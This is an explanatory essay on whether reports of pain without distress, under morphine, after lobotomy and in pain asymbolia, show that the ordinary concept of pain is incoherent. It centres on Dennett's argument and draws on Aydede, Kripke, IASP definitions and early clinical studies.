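# Do dissociations of pain undermine the ordinary concept of pain?

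## What does the ordinary concept of pain contain?

A dissociation of pain is a case in which some features of pain occur without others that normally accompany them. Some people who take morphine, some who have had a lobotomy (an operation that cuts connections of the brain's frontal lobes) and some with a rare brain injury called pain asymbolia say that they are in pain but do not mind it. The ordinary concept of pain, or folk concept, is what people without special theory take pain to be, as shown by how they use the word. In *Why You Can't Make a Computer that Feels Pain*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) argued from the morphine and lobotomy reports that nothing could meet all of this concept's requirements at once. If Dennett is right, no theory of pain can satisfy the concept, and neither can a computer built to such a theory.

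Damasio (1994), in *Descartes' Error*, describes such a patient, a man with trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder in which a touch or a breeze on the cheek can set off stabbing pain. Before his operation he sat crouched in bed and hardly moved, for fear of bringing on another attack. The surgeon, Almeida Lima, performed a modified leucotomy (lobotomy). Two days later the man was playing cards. When Lima asked about the pain, the man answered cheerfully, "Oh, the pains are the same, but I feel fine now, thank you."

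The patient said that his pains were the same but that he felt fine, and it is hard to see how both could be true, since these were the pains that had kept him crouched in bed. People normally take a man's word on whether he is in pain, and this man had lived with the pain and knew the word. That makes it hard to reply that, if he felt fine, the pains must have gone and he was misdescribing whatever was left. Nearly everyone would say that pain feels bad and that the sufferer knows best whether he has it, but here those two beliefs support opposite conclusions about whether he was in pain. Damasio told the story from memory, years afterwards, so it is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as evidence about what lobotomy does.

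### The ordinary features

People feel pains in parts of the body. They say "my wisdom tooth aches", and they guard the tooth. But a pain can't quite be a condition of the body that one perceives, as one sees a bruise, even though this way of talking makes it sound like one. Murat Aydede explains why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pain*. Someone who reports a pain in her hand doesn't take the report back when the doctor finds the hand healthy, whereas someone who reports seeing a dark patch on her hand does take it back when she learns that she was hallucinating. In *What Is a Pain in a Body Part?*, Aydede (2020) gives the example of John, whose toe starts to hurt after a long run because of an inflamed nerve in his lower back, although his back doesn't hurt.

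Pain is also a conscious experience. If "pain" were just a name for damage in the thigh, a man with a damaged thigh and a perfectly effective painkiller would still be in pain, and a man who suffers terribly with nothing wrong in his thigh would not be. Both results sound wrong, and Aydede concludes that the word refers to the experience, not the injury. This fits awkwardly with sentences that locate pain in a body part, since experiences are in the head if anywhere, and toes do not have them. He regards this as a puzzle about what such sentences mean, not a contradiction, and points out that doctors and patients talk both ways every day without any known problems as a result.

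The ordinary concept also gives sufferers authority about their own pain. A doctor may tell John that he is wrong about the cause of his pain, but would be unlikely to tell him that his toe doesn't hurt. Pain is also unpleasant, and it moves people to act, for example by pulling a hand away, nursing a wrist or taking aspirin. Dennett remarks that inflicting pain is a reliable "behavior-modifier, tongue loosener, punishment".

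A feature can be part of the ordinary picture of a thing even if some instances lack it, as flight is for birds even though penguins can't fly. Unpleasantness might belong to pain in the same way, as something people expect but that pains can occasionally lack. The much stronger awfulness claim is that nothing is a pain unless it is awful to the one who has it. This claim is more plausible if "awful" means unpleasant to some degree, since a paper cut can hurt without being awful in the usual sense. Researchers have since used surveys to test whether people with no special theory of pain hold the strong claim or only the weak one.

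### Being right about pain and noticing it

The sufferer's authority covers two claims that are easily confused. Incorrigibility is the claim that if you believe you are in pain, you are in pain. Self-intimation is the claim that if you are in pain, you know it. Either could be true without the other. A person might never be wrong in thinking she is in pain and yet overlook some of her pains, or she might notice every pain and occasionally imagine one.

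Dennett describes a hypnotist who tells a subject that on waking he will believe he has a pain in his wrist, and the suggestion works. If beliefs about one's own pain are incorrigible, the subject now has a pain in his wrist, because he believes he does. Anyone who finds it more natural to say that the hypnotist has only planted a false belief has given up the incorrigibility claim, at least for this case.

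Wounded soldiers are a useful example for self-intimation. Dennett notes that soldiers waiting for treatment in the safety of a field hospital often show no discomfort from serious wounds, but complain bitterly when someone takes a blood sample clumsily. If self-intimation holds, a soldier who knows of no pain from his wound has none; otherwise, the wound may be hurting him without his noticing. Ordinary English doesn't settle the question. Dennett found a textbook that described nitrous oxide (laughing gas) as making people "insensible to pain", which suggests that the pain is there but they don't notice it. The same book listed the gas among the drugs that prevent pain, and readers accept both phrases without difficulty.

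Evidence against self-intimation need not be evidence against incorrigibility, or vice versa. A soldier who overlooked a pain would be a counterexample to self-intimation but not to incorrigibility, because he never falsely believed he was in pain. The card player's case tests only incorrigibility, since he didn't overlook anything. He said he had pains, and apparently believed it, while he was enjoying his game.

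Both claims rest on the thought that with pain there is no difference between how things seem and how they are. One can seem to see an apple where there is none, but Kripke (1980) held in *Naming and Necessity* that whatever feels like pain is pain. On his view, if one's situation is, so far as one can tell from the inside, the same as it would be if one had a pain, then one has a pain. Kripke adds, in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we pick pain out "by its immediate phenomenological quality", that is, by how it feels.

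Kripke's claim is about feeling, whereas incorrigibility is about belief. A nervous patient in the dentist's chair might believe for a second that the drill is hurting her when she has felt only the cold of the water. If that can happen, it refutes incorrigibility but not Kripke's claim. Dennett at first took Kripke to be committed to incorrigibility. He reports that Kripke denied this at a philosophers' meeting in December 1974, which left Dennett unsure what Kripke meant by an "epistemic situation". Kripke's claim also doesn't settle whether the card player is in pain. It implies that he is if what he has feels like pain, but people who disagree about him disagree about whether something can feel like pain when it no longer feels bad.

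### Sensory, affective and motivational components

Scientists who study pain divide it into components. The sensory component is a pain's location, quality and intensity, such as a fairly strong throb low on the left side. The affective component is the pain's unpleasantness. The motivational component is the urge to withdraw, protect the body or make the pain stop.

The division of pain into three parts goes back to a 1968 paper by Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey, though they divided it differently. According to Melzack in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, their dimensions were the sensory-discriminative, the motivational-affective and the cognitive-evaluative. The last includes what a person believes and remembers about the situation. Casey and Lorenz (2000) later wrote in *The Determinants of Pain Revisited* that combining motivation and affect in one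 term had created conceptual problems for research. Clinicians still use the 1968 scheme, but separating how bad a pain feels from what it drives a person to do helps in asking whether a pain can fail to be awful.

Everyday speech already lets us distinguish how strong a pain is from how much we mind it. Dennett imagines someone who can't bear the dentist and has treatment for it. Afterwards she might say that the drilling hurts as intensely as ever but she can now stand it easily, or she might say that it no longer hurts as much. Ordinary speakers can tell that these are different reports, even if it is unclear how she could prove to a doubter which is correct.

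The same distinction appears when doctors ask patients to rate their pain. Kollenburg, Kurt and colleagues (2024), in *Cingulotomy*, report on a woman who had constant pain down her right side after a stroke and rated it on average at 9 out of 10. Surgeons made small lesions in her anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep between the two halves of the brain that contributes to the emotional side of pain. For several weeks nothing changed. From about the fourteenth week she cried less, her ratings varied between 2 and 8, and she said that the pain no longer bothered her even when she rated it high. After 26 weeks the pain was gone. Her ratings fell along with her distress, so the case doesn't cleanly separate the two, but for some weeks she gave high ratings to a pain that she said didn't bother her.

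"I don't mind it" is ambiguous, however. It could mean that the pain is no longer unpleasant, or that it still feels bad but the person has stopped worrying about it or has lost the urge to do anything about it. Only the first would be a counterexample to the awfulness claim, and we can't tell from a cheerful remark during a card game which is true of the speaker.

### The official definition

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) sets the standard terminology for pain research. Under its 2020 definition, a pain is an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with an injury or the threat of one, or that is like the experiences that do. On this definition, an experience that is not unpleasant is not pain, even if the person having it calls it pain.

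The original 1979 definition of pain included the word "unpleasant". In *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) report that their task force first proposed replacing it with "aversive", but changed its mind after receiving 808 responses from 46 countries. Many people found "aversive" hard to understand or translate. The words also differed in meaning. The task force used "unpleasant" for the bad feeling and "aversive" for a bad feeling that also changes what one is motivated to do. Some people, such as athletes, do not avoid pains they find unpleasant. The task force therefore included the affective component in the definition but did not require the motivational one.

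In a note to the 1979 version, IASP said more bluntly that experiences that resemble pain but are not unpleasant, such as pricking, "should not be called pain". Yet in the same note it told readers to accept an experience as pain if people regard it as pain and report it in the way they report pain from an injury. Both instructions seem to apply to the card player, with opposite results. IASP probably never had him in mind. The second instruction protects patients from disbelief when doctors can find no injury. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues told the task force that the old definition confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is in pain. This seems right, because a rule for detecting pain can have exceptions without making pain itself contradictory. In the 2020 notes, IASP no longer mentions pricking and asks only that a person's report of pain "should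 be respected".

None of this shows what ordinary speakers believe, because a committee chose these words for clinics and laboratories. But it is striking that specialists defining pain included both unpleasantness and the sufferer's own report.

### Four charges against a concept

A critic who calls a concept defective may mean any of four things. One is that the concept is vague. As a shoe gets tighter, pressure turns into pain, but nobody can say exactly when. Most useful concepts have unclear boundaries like this, and people still manage to use them.

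The concept of pain, or at least the word for it, may also be ambiguous. Perhaps "pain" sometimes refers to an experience and sometimes to whatever is going on in the toe. If so, two sentences that seem incompatible may both be true because they use the word in different senses. Dennett considers a similar split between "a pain", which one can count, and "some pain", which one can't. He thinks it would change the concept little.

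A concept can be mistaken without being incoherent. People once classed whales as fish, which was coherent but false, and whales still existed. Valerie Hardcastle makes a similar charge about the ordinary concept of pain in *The Myth of Pain* (1999). According to Aydede's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people ordinarily think of pain as one simple sensation, when it is in fact a complex of several dimensions that can occur separately.

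Dennett argues that the ordinary concept of pain is self-contradictory, meaning that it sets conditions nothing could meet together. Similarly, no village can have a resident barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves, because he could neither shave himself nor leave himself unshaved. We can know this without searching any village. Dennett derives the "irredeemable incoherency" of the concept of pain from the incorrigibility claim, the awfulness claim and reports like the card player's. His argument works only if the concept requires both claims to hold without exception. If pains are only usually awful, or people are only usually right about having them, the card player's case is strange but doesn't show that the concept is contradictory.

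## How does Dennett argue that the concept contradicts itself?

Dennett reaches the clash between incorrigibility and awfulness only in the last few pages of his essay. He spends most of it on a flow chart of what happens in the nervous system when someone is hurt. The chart lets him separate things that nearly always happen together in pain and ask of each whether there could be pain without it. He is answering a skeptic who thinks no computer could feel pain, so he sets out to list what physiologists know, add the odder things patients report, and see whether there is any of it that an engineer couldn't reproduce in a computer.

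### The flow chart

By 1965 researchers had two rival theories of pain. According to specificity theory, pain is a separate sense, like vision or hearing, with its own nerves. According to pattern theory, no nerves are specific to pain, and pain results from intense stimulation of ordinary nerves. Melzack and Wall (1965), in *Pain Mechanisms*, proposed instead that a "gate" in the spinal cord adjusts the signals from the skin before they produce pain.

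In Dennett's version of their theory, two kinds of nerve fiber run to the gate from the nociceptors, the receptors that respond to harmful stimuli. C-fibers mostly transmit slow, aching pains, and A-fibers mostly transmit sharp, stabbing ones. Activity in the A-fibers also partly closes the gate to signals from the C-fibers. That would explain why rubbing a bruise helps, since rubbing excites the A-fibers.

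After the gate, the signals take two routes. The "old low path" runs through evolutionarily older parts of the brain, including the limbic system, and makes pain aversive. The "new high path" runs through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the neocortex, and lets people tell where a pain is and what it is like. So the two paths correspond roughly to the affective and sensory components of pain. Dennett had some evidence for this division. Direct stimulation of the limbic system and of parts of the brainstem produces strong aversion, much as a harmful stimulus does. But when the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the exposed cortex of conscious patients, he produced many different effects and almost no pain.

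Beyond this point Dennett had no anatomy to guide him. His remaining boxes stand for jobs that the brain must do somehow, and he admits that one structure might do several of them. A film can take one's mind off a toothache, so he puts a filter on the new high path to muffle pain signals when a person attends closely to something else. Reflexes bypass the filter, because distraction hardly affects them. The next box is for perceptual analysis. After that, one box is for belief and memory, because people in pain normally believe that they are and remember it later, and another is for desires and goals, because they want the pain to stop. A reasoning box receives only noise, since pain makes it hard to think. Speech and the muscles are at the far end.

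Dennett uses this chart to explain reports like the card player's. He holds that morphine acts mainly on the old low path and leaves the new high path fairly intact, so a patient can still say where the pain is and how strong it is, but the signals that would make him mind it no longer get through. Lobotomy leaves the old low path in place but cuts it off from a rich source of input in the frontal lobes. These details could be wrong without much harm to the argument, which needs only the more general idea that perceiving a pain and minding it depend on different processes.

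### Curare and amnesia

Dennett recounts that in the 1940s some doctors operated on patients under curare, a South American arrow poison that they mistook for a general anesthetic but that only paralyzes. The patients lay still during surgery and afterwards complained bitterly that they had felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors didn't believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children. Eventually one doctor took curare himself in an elaborate test and confirmed what the patients had said.

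Dennett then imagines combining curare with an amnestic, a drug that has no effect for some hours and then wipes out all memory of them. On his chart, curare cuts the arrow to the muscles and the amnestic cuts the arrow to memory. A patient who received both would not flinch during the operation or complain about it later. Most people would still think he had been in agony, and wouldn't accept the mixture for their own operations even if it were cheaper and safer than ordinary anesthesia. If they are right, there can be terrible pain without any pain behavior or later report.

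Dennett made up the amnestic, but the practice he describes resembled real anesthesia. Anesthesiologists routinely gave curare to prevent muscle spasms, and several of their other drugs caused some memory loss. A prominent anesthesiologist told him that when a patient might have been awake during surgery, "we give scopolamine to get us off the hook".

The usual reason for thinking that general anesthetics prevent pain rather than hide it is that they make people unconscious, and unconscious people can't feel pain. Dennett thinks this begs the question. Under light anesthesia without curare, a patient's body still jerks when the surgeon cuts, and without a theory of consciousness it is hard to rule out that the patient has an odd kind of paralysis rather than being unconscious. His own answer relies on the chart. General anesthetics suppress the reticular formation, a part of the brainstem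 that arouses the cortex. Signals from the wound still reach the cortex, but they die out there instead of spreading, so perceptual analysis never finishes. If pain normally results from a completed analysis, the anesthetics prevent it, even when the patient's body jerks.

That "if" matters because someone who thinks a pain can exist without the sufferer noticing it has no reason to accept that an unfinished analysis means there is no pain. Dennett returns to this disagreement when he discusses what people ordinarily believe.

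### Why no box is labeled "pain"

The chart has boxes for belief, desire and speech, but none for pain. Dennett tries adding one in the obvious place, between perceptual analysis and the reactions that follow. If the box only passes signals along, it adds nothing, because those signals were already on the chart. If it must also contain something terrible, it is hard to see how a box could do that. He imagines two little men inside, one of whom starts beating the other with chains whenever a light goes on. The box would then contain pain, but it would be the little man's pain, and what matters is whether the person is in pain.

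Dennett calls the chart "sub-personal", meaning that it describes how a person's parts work, whereas pain belongs to the whole person. Suppose a patient asks how an anesthetic works. The doctor explains that it stops the brain from interpreting certain signals, so the patient won't move, store memories of the operation or form a desire to escape. The patient then asks whether it stops the pain, and the doctor says that of course it does. That is a reasonable answer to give a patient, but the doctor can't derive it from his theory.

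To test whether the chart leaves out an inner feeling that has no effects of its own, Dennett imagines a man who fits the chart exactly but lacks this feeling. The man believes that he is in pain when someone hurts him, gives way under torture, and takes aspirin and talks about the relief. Dennett suggests that it would be absurd to tell this man he is lucky to be missing real pain. Melzack and Wall doubted that there is a pain center for a separate reason. So many regions of the brain contribute to pain that they considered the idea "pure fiction" unless virtually the whole brain counted as the center.

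So perhaps pain is some combination of the things on the chart, but it is hard to say which. Each arrow stands for a normal causal connection, and any of these connections could fail. Dennett says the main value of the chart is to "drive wedges of contingency" between features of pain that seem inseparable because they usually occur together.

Cutting some of the arrows would produce people who behave very strangely. In one case, which Dennett takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man says that his foot is very sore and points to it, but he nurses his hand and doesn't object when someone handles the foot roughly. In another, a man being beaten writhes, cries and says exactly where it hurts, but torture cannot make him do anything. Dennett suggests that masochists may be like this second man, or that the signal to their desire box has its sign reversed, so that they seek pain out.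 Some of these breakdowns happen, but as far as Dennett knows, others never have.

We may struggle to decide whether to call these cases pain, and more physiology may not help, since we could know exactly which arrows had failed and still disagree. We would need to know which features are essential to pain. Dennett thinks the only evidence about this is what people find it natural to believe and say about pain, and he finds contradictions there.

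### Two conflicts he thinks a theorist can settle

The mildest conflict is between "a pain" and "some pain". Talking about amounts of pain makes it sound like a substance. Doctors match the dose of morphine to the amount of pain, and too much morphine for too little pain can be dangerous. A physician wrote in 1883 that "pain is the antidote for morphine poisoning". Yet a throbbing in the foot seems more like an event or a state than a quantity of something. Dennett would let a theorist stipulate how the two ways of talking are related and ignore any usage that doesn't fit.

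It is harder to settle whether there can be pains that nobody feels. An unfelt pain sounds absurd, but people also talk as if pain and awareness of it were separate. For example, describing someone as "congenitally insensitive to pain" makes it sound as if he has pains he doesn't feel. Sufferers may have a similar impression, since the pain they want to be rid of seems to them "a brute presence" and not just a way of perceiving something.

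Dennett thinks that neither introspection nor physiology can show which view is right, because each has ordinary intuitions behind it. He therefore chooses on practical grounds. He thinks any unified theory will have to treat pain as normally resulting from perceptual analysis, so he adopts the view that pains exist only when someone perceives them. He says openly that he is replacing part of the ordinary concept, because that concept can't settle the question. Some later summaries of the essay attribute the opposite view to him.

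Even so, this choice doesn't tell him where on the chart pain begins. Perceptual analysis can leave someone ready to say "I'm in pain", give them a belief, change what they want and lay down a memory, and it can have some of these effects without the others. We still need to know which of them a state must produce to be a pain.

### Incorrigibility against awfulness

Dennett considers two answers to that question, both of which he thinks people firmly believe. One is that a person's access to her own pain is "privileged or infallible or incorrigible". The other is that pains are essentially awful, which he illustrates with a line from *Paradise Lost*, "Pain is perfect misery, the worst of evils". He narrows the claim about access to incorrigibility alone, and then derives a consequence:

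- Incorrigibility: if someone believes she is in pain, she is in pain.
- Awfulness: if someone is in pain, she is undergoing something awful.
- Therefore, if someone believes she is in pain, she is undergoing something awful.

The derivation is valid, so if the conclusion is false, one of the premises must be false too. Dennett thinks the conclusion is false. A belief that one is in pain is not itself a pain, and there is nothing awful about a belief. It seems possible, then, to have such a belief without undergoing anything awful. He adds that this happens routinely with people on morphine. That gives him one more statement to set beside the two premises:

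- Exception: someone believes she is in pain and is undergoing nothing awful.

Write B for "she believes she is in pain", P for "she is in pain" and A for "she is undergoing something awful". Incorrigibility is then "if B, then P", awfulness is "if P, then A", and the exception is "B and not A". Any two of these can be true together:

- Incorrigibility and awfulness are both true if everyone who believes she is in pain is undergoing something awful.
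- Incorrigibility and the exception are both true if the card player is in pain and his pain isn't awful.
- Awfulness and the exception are both true if he believes he is in pain and is wrong.

But the three can't all be true. If he believes he is in pain, incorrigibility implies that he is, and awfulness then implies that he is undergoing something awful, which the exception denies.

Incorrigibility and awfulness therefore conflict only once we accept the exception, whereas the rule about the village barber contradicts itself on its own. If the exception were purely a medical discovery, the ordinary concept would look mistaken, as the classification of whales as fish was, rather than incoherent. So it matters that Dennett calls the exception logically possible before he says that it happens. On his view, anyone who thinks about what belief is can see that someone might believe they are in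 pain when nothing awful is going on. The morphine patients confirm this, but he could make the argument without them.

A few unusual patients could cast doubt on whether even an ordinary toothache is a pain, because Dennett presents incorrigibility as a condition on pain in general. On this account, a toothache is a pain only if it belongs to a kind of state that is always awful and that nobody could falsely believe she was in. If even one person could believe she was in a state of that kind while undergoing nothing awful, then no kind of state meets both conditions. The toothache would then not count as a pain, even though it is awful and the sufferer certainly believes she has it.

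Dennett gives little support for the claim that the concept of pain includes awfulness. He points out that people who accept incorrigibility about pain usually accept it about other sensations too, so something else has to distinguish pain from those, and awfulness "seems as good a candidate as any". But pain's throbbing or stabbing quality, which is separate from its unpleasantness, might distinguish it just as well. In a footnote, he agrees with the philosopher Roger Trigg that someone could conceivably be in severe pain without disliking it, however unusual that would be. If that is right, the concept doesn't require pains to be awful, and the contradiction disappears. In another footnote, he agrees with George Pitcher that the debate over whether all pains are unpleasant "has no winner".

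Dennett mostly assumes that the concept of pain requires both awfulness and incorrigibility. He might say that people are torn about whether pain must be awful, and that this is another sign of disorder in their thinking. But people can be drawn to conflicting claims without having a concept that requires all of them.

### Stronger and weaker versions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aydede reconstructs the argument differently. His patient sincerely believes that she is having a pain and that it is not painful at all. In this version she is infallible about both beliefs, so both must be true. But if pains are essentially painful, her pain must be painful, which contradicts her second belief.

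Aydede derives the contradiction entirely from the patient's own beliefs, so he doesn't need to show separately that she is undergoing nothing awful. But while Dennett assumes in his derivation only that she can't be wrong in believing that she is in pain, Aydede must also assume that she can't be wrong about whether the pain is painful. One could accept the first assumption and doubt the second. A man who has lived with backache for years may be certain that he has it but unsure whether it is still unpleasant or he has just got used to it. Still, Aydede's reading has some basis, since Dennett's first, looser statement about access could cover both kinds of belief.

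A loose summary of the argument can lose the contradiction. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities, a research center at Oxford, describes a clash between the idea that we mind any pain we have and the idea that "we know when we are having a pain". Read literally, the second idea is self-intimation, the claim that if we are in pain, we know it. The card player is consistent with both ideas. He doesn't mind what he has, so by the first idea it isn't a pain, and self-intimation applies only to people who are in pain. The contradiction requires incorrigibility, the claim that if we believe we are in pain, we are.

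Dennett also mentions a version about speech instead of belief, which holds that anyone who sincerely says she is in pain, and knows what the words mean, is in pain. He thinks his argument works even more directly against this version, presumably because we can hear what morphine patients say and don't have to infer what they believe.

### Ways out

To escape the contradiction, we have to give up incorrigibility, awfulness or the exception. If we give up incorrigibility, we can say that the card player falsely believes he is in pain, but then a surgeon could be right to tell a patient that she isn't in pain when she sincerely insists that she is. If we give up awfulness, the card player is right about his pains, but we need some other account of what makes them pains.

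The exception requires that the patient both believe he is in pain and undergo nothing awful, so we can reject it by denying either condition. We might say that he is still undergoing something awful but has stopped caring about it, as a mountaineer may feel terrible cold but be too pleased with the view to mind. According to Aydede in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lobotomy and morphine patients probably do still feel the unpleasantness of their pain, whereas people with pain asymbolia don't even seem to feel it. He thinks Dennett relied on the lobotomy and morphine cases and treated them as if they were as extreme as asymbolia.

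Asymbolia plays no part in Dennett's argument. Duval and Klein (2025) credit Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007) with introducing philosophers to the condition. In an article on Grahek, Klein and Duval note that earlier writers had been more interested in patients on morphine. According to Aydede's review of the book, Grahek regarded asymbolia as the only clear-cut case of someone who feels pain without being in pain. If Grahek was right, Dennett's actual patients are poor evidence for the exception. Dennett could still claim that such a patient is possible, but a critic who doubts that morphine patients are undergoing nothing awful could doubt that too.

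### The heroic line

The other way to give up the exception is to say that the patient doesn't really believe he is in pain. Dennett calls this the "heroic line". On this view, nobody can believe he is in pain unless he understands what pain is, and anyone who understands what pain is believes that pains are awful. So a person who believes he is in pain also believes he is experiencing something awful. If people can't be wrong about their own experiences, then anyone who believes he is in pain is experiencing something awful, as incorrigibility and awfulness together imply.

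On this view the card player, who felt fine, didn't believe that he had pains. He sincerely said that he did, but he was mistaken about what he believed. People therefore lose their authority over their own beliefs. Someone can be sure that he is in pain if he believes it, but, as Dennett puts it, "who knows if my apparent belief is a genuine belief?" This is weaker than the authority people had in mind when they said that sufferers know best.

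The patients' behavior doesn't support the heroic line either. Dennett points out that they knew the word "pain" before their treatment, and he knows of no evidence that morphine or lobotomy makes people forget what words mean. They don't repeat the word mechanically, and they aren't badly confused about other things. The only reason to say that they no longer understand the concept is that they apply it to something that isn't awful, and whether that can be a correct use is the point in dispute.

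In *Pain and Incorrigibility*, the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan discusses a similar, more recent view. We normally identify a belief by its causes and effects. The belief that one is in intense pain normally causes anxiety and distress, and perhaps it must. If it must, then whatever leads the calm morphine patient to say "the pain is intense" is not the belief that he is in intense pain. This version doesn't require the patient to have forgotten what pain is. However, it applies only to intense pains, and Langland-Hassan admits that the case for making pain depend on the sufferer's assessment is "less than conclusive".

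It also raises the original problem again, this time about belief. The card player's state led him to report pains, as a belief that he was in pain would, but it didn't make him afraid or keep him still. To decide whether he had that belief, we have to decide which of its usual effects are essential to it, which is no easier than deciding the same about pain.

### What Dennett recommends

Dennett thinks the heroic line is defensible but doesn't recommend it. He would rather give up incorrigibility about pain, and even the idea that pain has any essential features. Pain would then be whatever "natural kind" of state scientists find, "if they ever do find any", that normally produces all the normal effects of pain. A natural kind is one that exists in nature and isn't merely defined by scientists.

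The word "normally" removes the contradiction. A state of the right kind would still be pain even if it failed to make someone distressed, or failed to make him believe he was in pain. So whether the card player is in pain would depend on what scientists found. If they identified pain with a state that arises during perceptual analysis, and lobotomy left that state intact, he would be right that his pains were the same. If they identified it with a state that depends on the old low path, and lobotomy had abolished that state, he would be wrong, however sincere he was.

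Dennett expects brain science to settle other old questions in the same way: whether masochists enjoy pain, whether general anesthetics prevent it, and whether there are unfelt pains. The last question is a little surprising, because a few pages earlier he had decided that pains exist only when someone perceives them. Presumably that decision was provisional, and a better theory could overturn it.

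Dennett accepts that scientists could not simply discover the answers, because they would first have to make a "somewhat arbitrary decision about what pain is". People may well object that deciding to call a state pain cannot make it pain, because it either hurts or it doesn't, regardless of what is convenient for the theorist. Dennett agrees that people ordinarily think of pain this way, and he advises them to stop. He concedes that anyone who refuses will see his theory as only a theory of "what I illicitly choose to call pain".

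## What do people report under morphine and after lobotomy?

Dennett's argument depends on cases in which people believe they are in pain but undergo nothing awful, and he thinks morphine routinely produces such cases. According to Dennett, people who take morphine, or a dose of nitrous oxide too small to put them to sleep, commonly say the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. He says lobotomy patients describe their pain in much the same way. Because of this resemblance, some researchers called the effect of morphine a "reversible pharmacological leucotomy".

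People who take aspirin, by contrast, say that the pain has gone or eased, not that they have stopped minding it. Dennett points out that aspirin is also unusual because it works mainly at the injury, where it counteracts bradykinin, a substance that keeps stimulating the nociceptors after the initial damage.

Dennett gives no figures for how many patients say they don't mind their pain, but he says that such reports are normal and that they come in many different words from people "of every degree of sophistication". Older clinical papers describe what patients said and did in more detail, and their accounts are messier than his summary.

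### Morphine in the laboratory

Wolff, Hardy and Goodell, in *Studies on Pain* (1940), tested morphine on themselves because they thought it unreasonable to expect anyone else to endure the procedure. They directed heat at a small patch of skin for three seconds and found the lowest intensity that hurt. Then they injected morphine and repeated the measurement every ten minutes until the threshold returned to normal. Each of the three did this 18 times, at doses from 0.1 to 30 milligrams. They measured one another so that none of them knew how much their own threshold had changed, and occasionally they injected only salt water.

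At 30 milligrams, morphine doubled the subjects' pain threshold, and heat regularly blistered their skin without hurting. Within about five minutes of taking morphine they felt that all was going well, and later they became apathetic. These changes in mood outlasted the effect on the threshold by many hours. At the highest dose they vomited repeatedly and violently, but this upset them no more than rinsing out their mouths normally would.

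This suggests that the indifference isn't specific to pain. The three researchers felt sick, in waves that lasted up to eight hours, and they were calm about that too. We wouldn't conclude from this that their nausea had stopped being unpleasant. Likewise, someone on morphine could be calm about a pain that still feels bad.

Wolff, Hardy and Goodell, in *Measurement of the Effect on the Pain Threshold of Acetylsalicylic Acid* (1941), did the same experiment with aspirin, which raised their pain threshold by at most about 35 percent and made them slightly relaxed, but neither content nor apathetic. This fits Dennett's contrast between the drugs, except that morphine reduces pain as well as producing indifference. In these experiments, it raised the threshold almost three times as much as aspirin did.

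Wolff and his colleagues concluded that morphine makes people less able to perceive pain and also detaches the pain they do perceive from the usual reaction of fear, flight or fight. As an example of the second effect, the researchers mention patients with severe colic, who often say after morphine that the pain is still there but seems to have no significance. Cats provide some evidence that the two effects are separate, since opiates also raise their pain threshold but tend to make them frenzied.

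### Whether the pain or the drug comes first

Dennett reports that people who receive morphine before an operation say afterwards that they feel no pain, although they aren't numb. People who receive it when they are already in pain say that the pain continues but they don't mind it. He suggests that by the time people are in pain, signals on the old low path have prepared the brain to interpret what it receives as pain, and that morphine can't quickly undo this.

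The experiments on timing suggest another explanation, that pain counteracts part of what morphine does. Wolff and colleagues inflated a blood-pressure cuff around the arm and left it there for 40 minutes while the pain grew. They found that if this kind of pain began before the dose, it could remove most of morphine's effect on the threshold, but only about a quarter of aspirin's. The contentment from morphine was weaker than usual but still obvious. Adrenaline had a similar effect. In one subject, 15 milligrams of morphine normally raised the threshold by about 70 percent, but by only 25 percent after an injection of adrenaline.

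So people who are already in pain may find that it dulls only a little and that they mostly become indifferent to it. That is close to what Dennett's patients say, and it gives us some reason to believe them when they say the pain is as strong as before. The evidence is indirect, though, because a drug could leave the threshold (the amount of heat at which pain begins) unchanged while making a severe pain feel weaker.

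Dennett returns to the dental patient who says that the drilling is as intense as ever but that she can now stand it. He thinks it would support her report if we found that the treatment had reduced only the later effects of the pain signals, such as their effects on her goals and memory. If the signals were already weaker at an early stage, it would be more natural to say that the drilling hurt less.

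Researchers have since made such measurements in rats. *Morphine modulation of pain processing in medial and lateral pain pathways* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2009) reports recordings from single neurons in four brain areas of awake rats. Two of the areas belong to the pathway usually associated with the sensory component of pain, and the other two, including the anterior cingulate cortex, to the pathway associated with the affective component. Morphine weakened the response to painful heat in all four. This seems to conflict with Dennett's account, on which morphine largely spares the new high path. However, the rats received morphine before the heat, and people who receive morphine before a painful stimulus report no pain. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when someone who is already suffering receives the drug.

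Nitrous oxide fits Dennett's chart even less well. He says it reduces transmission between the thalamus and the cortex, and that connection is part of the new high path. On his own account, it should make pains less intense or harder to locate. Yet he includes it among the drugs that leave pain as intense as ever.

### Five patients in Cleveland

Egas Moniz and Almeida Lima, the card player's surgeon, introduced lobotomy in its modern form in 1935, and Walter Freeman and James Watts brought it to the United States. Williams's *Prefrontal Lobotomy for the Relief of Intractable Pain* describes five patients who had the operation for pain at the Cleveland Clinic in the late 1940s. Only one clearly gave the kind of report Dennett describes.

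One woman, aged 52, had nerve pain in her face after shingles, along with long-standing depression and a dependence on sedatives. Two months after her lobotomy, she said that the pain persisted but didn't trouble her. By November of the following year, she no longer complained of pain. A woman of 58 with cancer of the ear reported something similar. The day after her operation, she admitted to pain when asked directly but didn't ask for sedatives. She was also apathetic and incontinent. Six weeks later, she said that she had no pain.

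In two other cases the first operation failed. A man of 65 had surgery on only one side of the brain, and within five months his pain was as severe as ever. A woman of 62 with kidney cancer had a smaller operation and complained of excruciating pain within days. The surgeons then performed a standard lobotomy. Afterward she seemed less anxious and had less pain, although Williams had not followed her for long.

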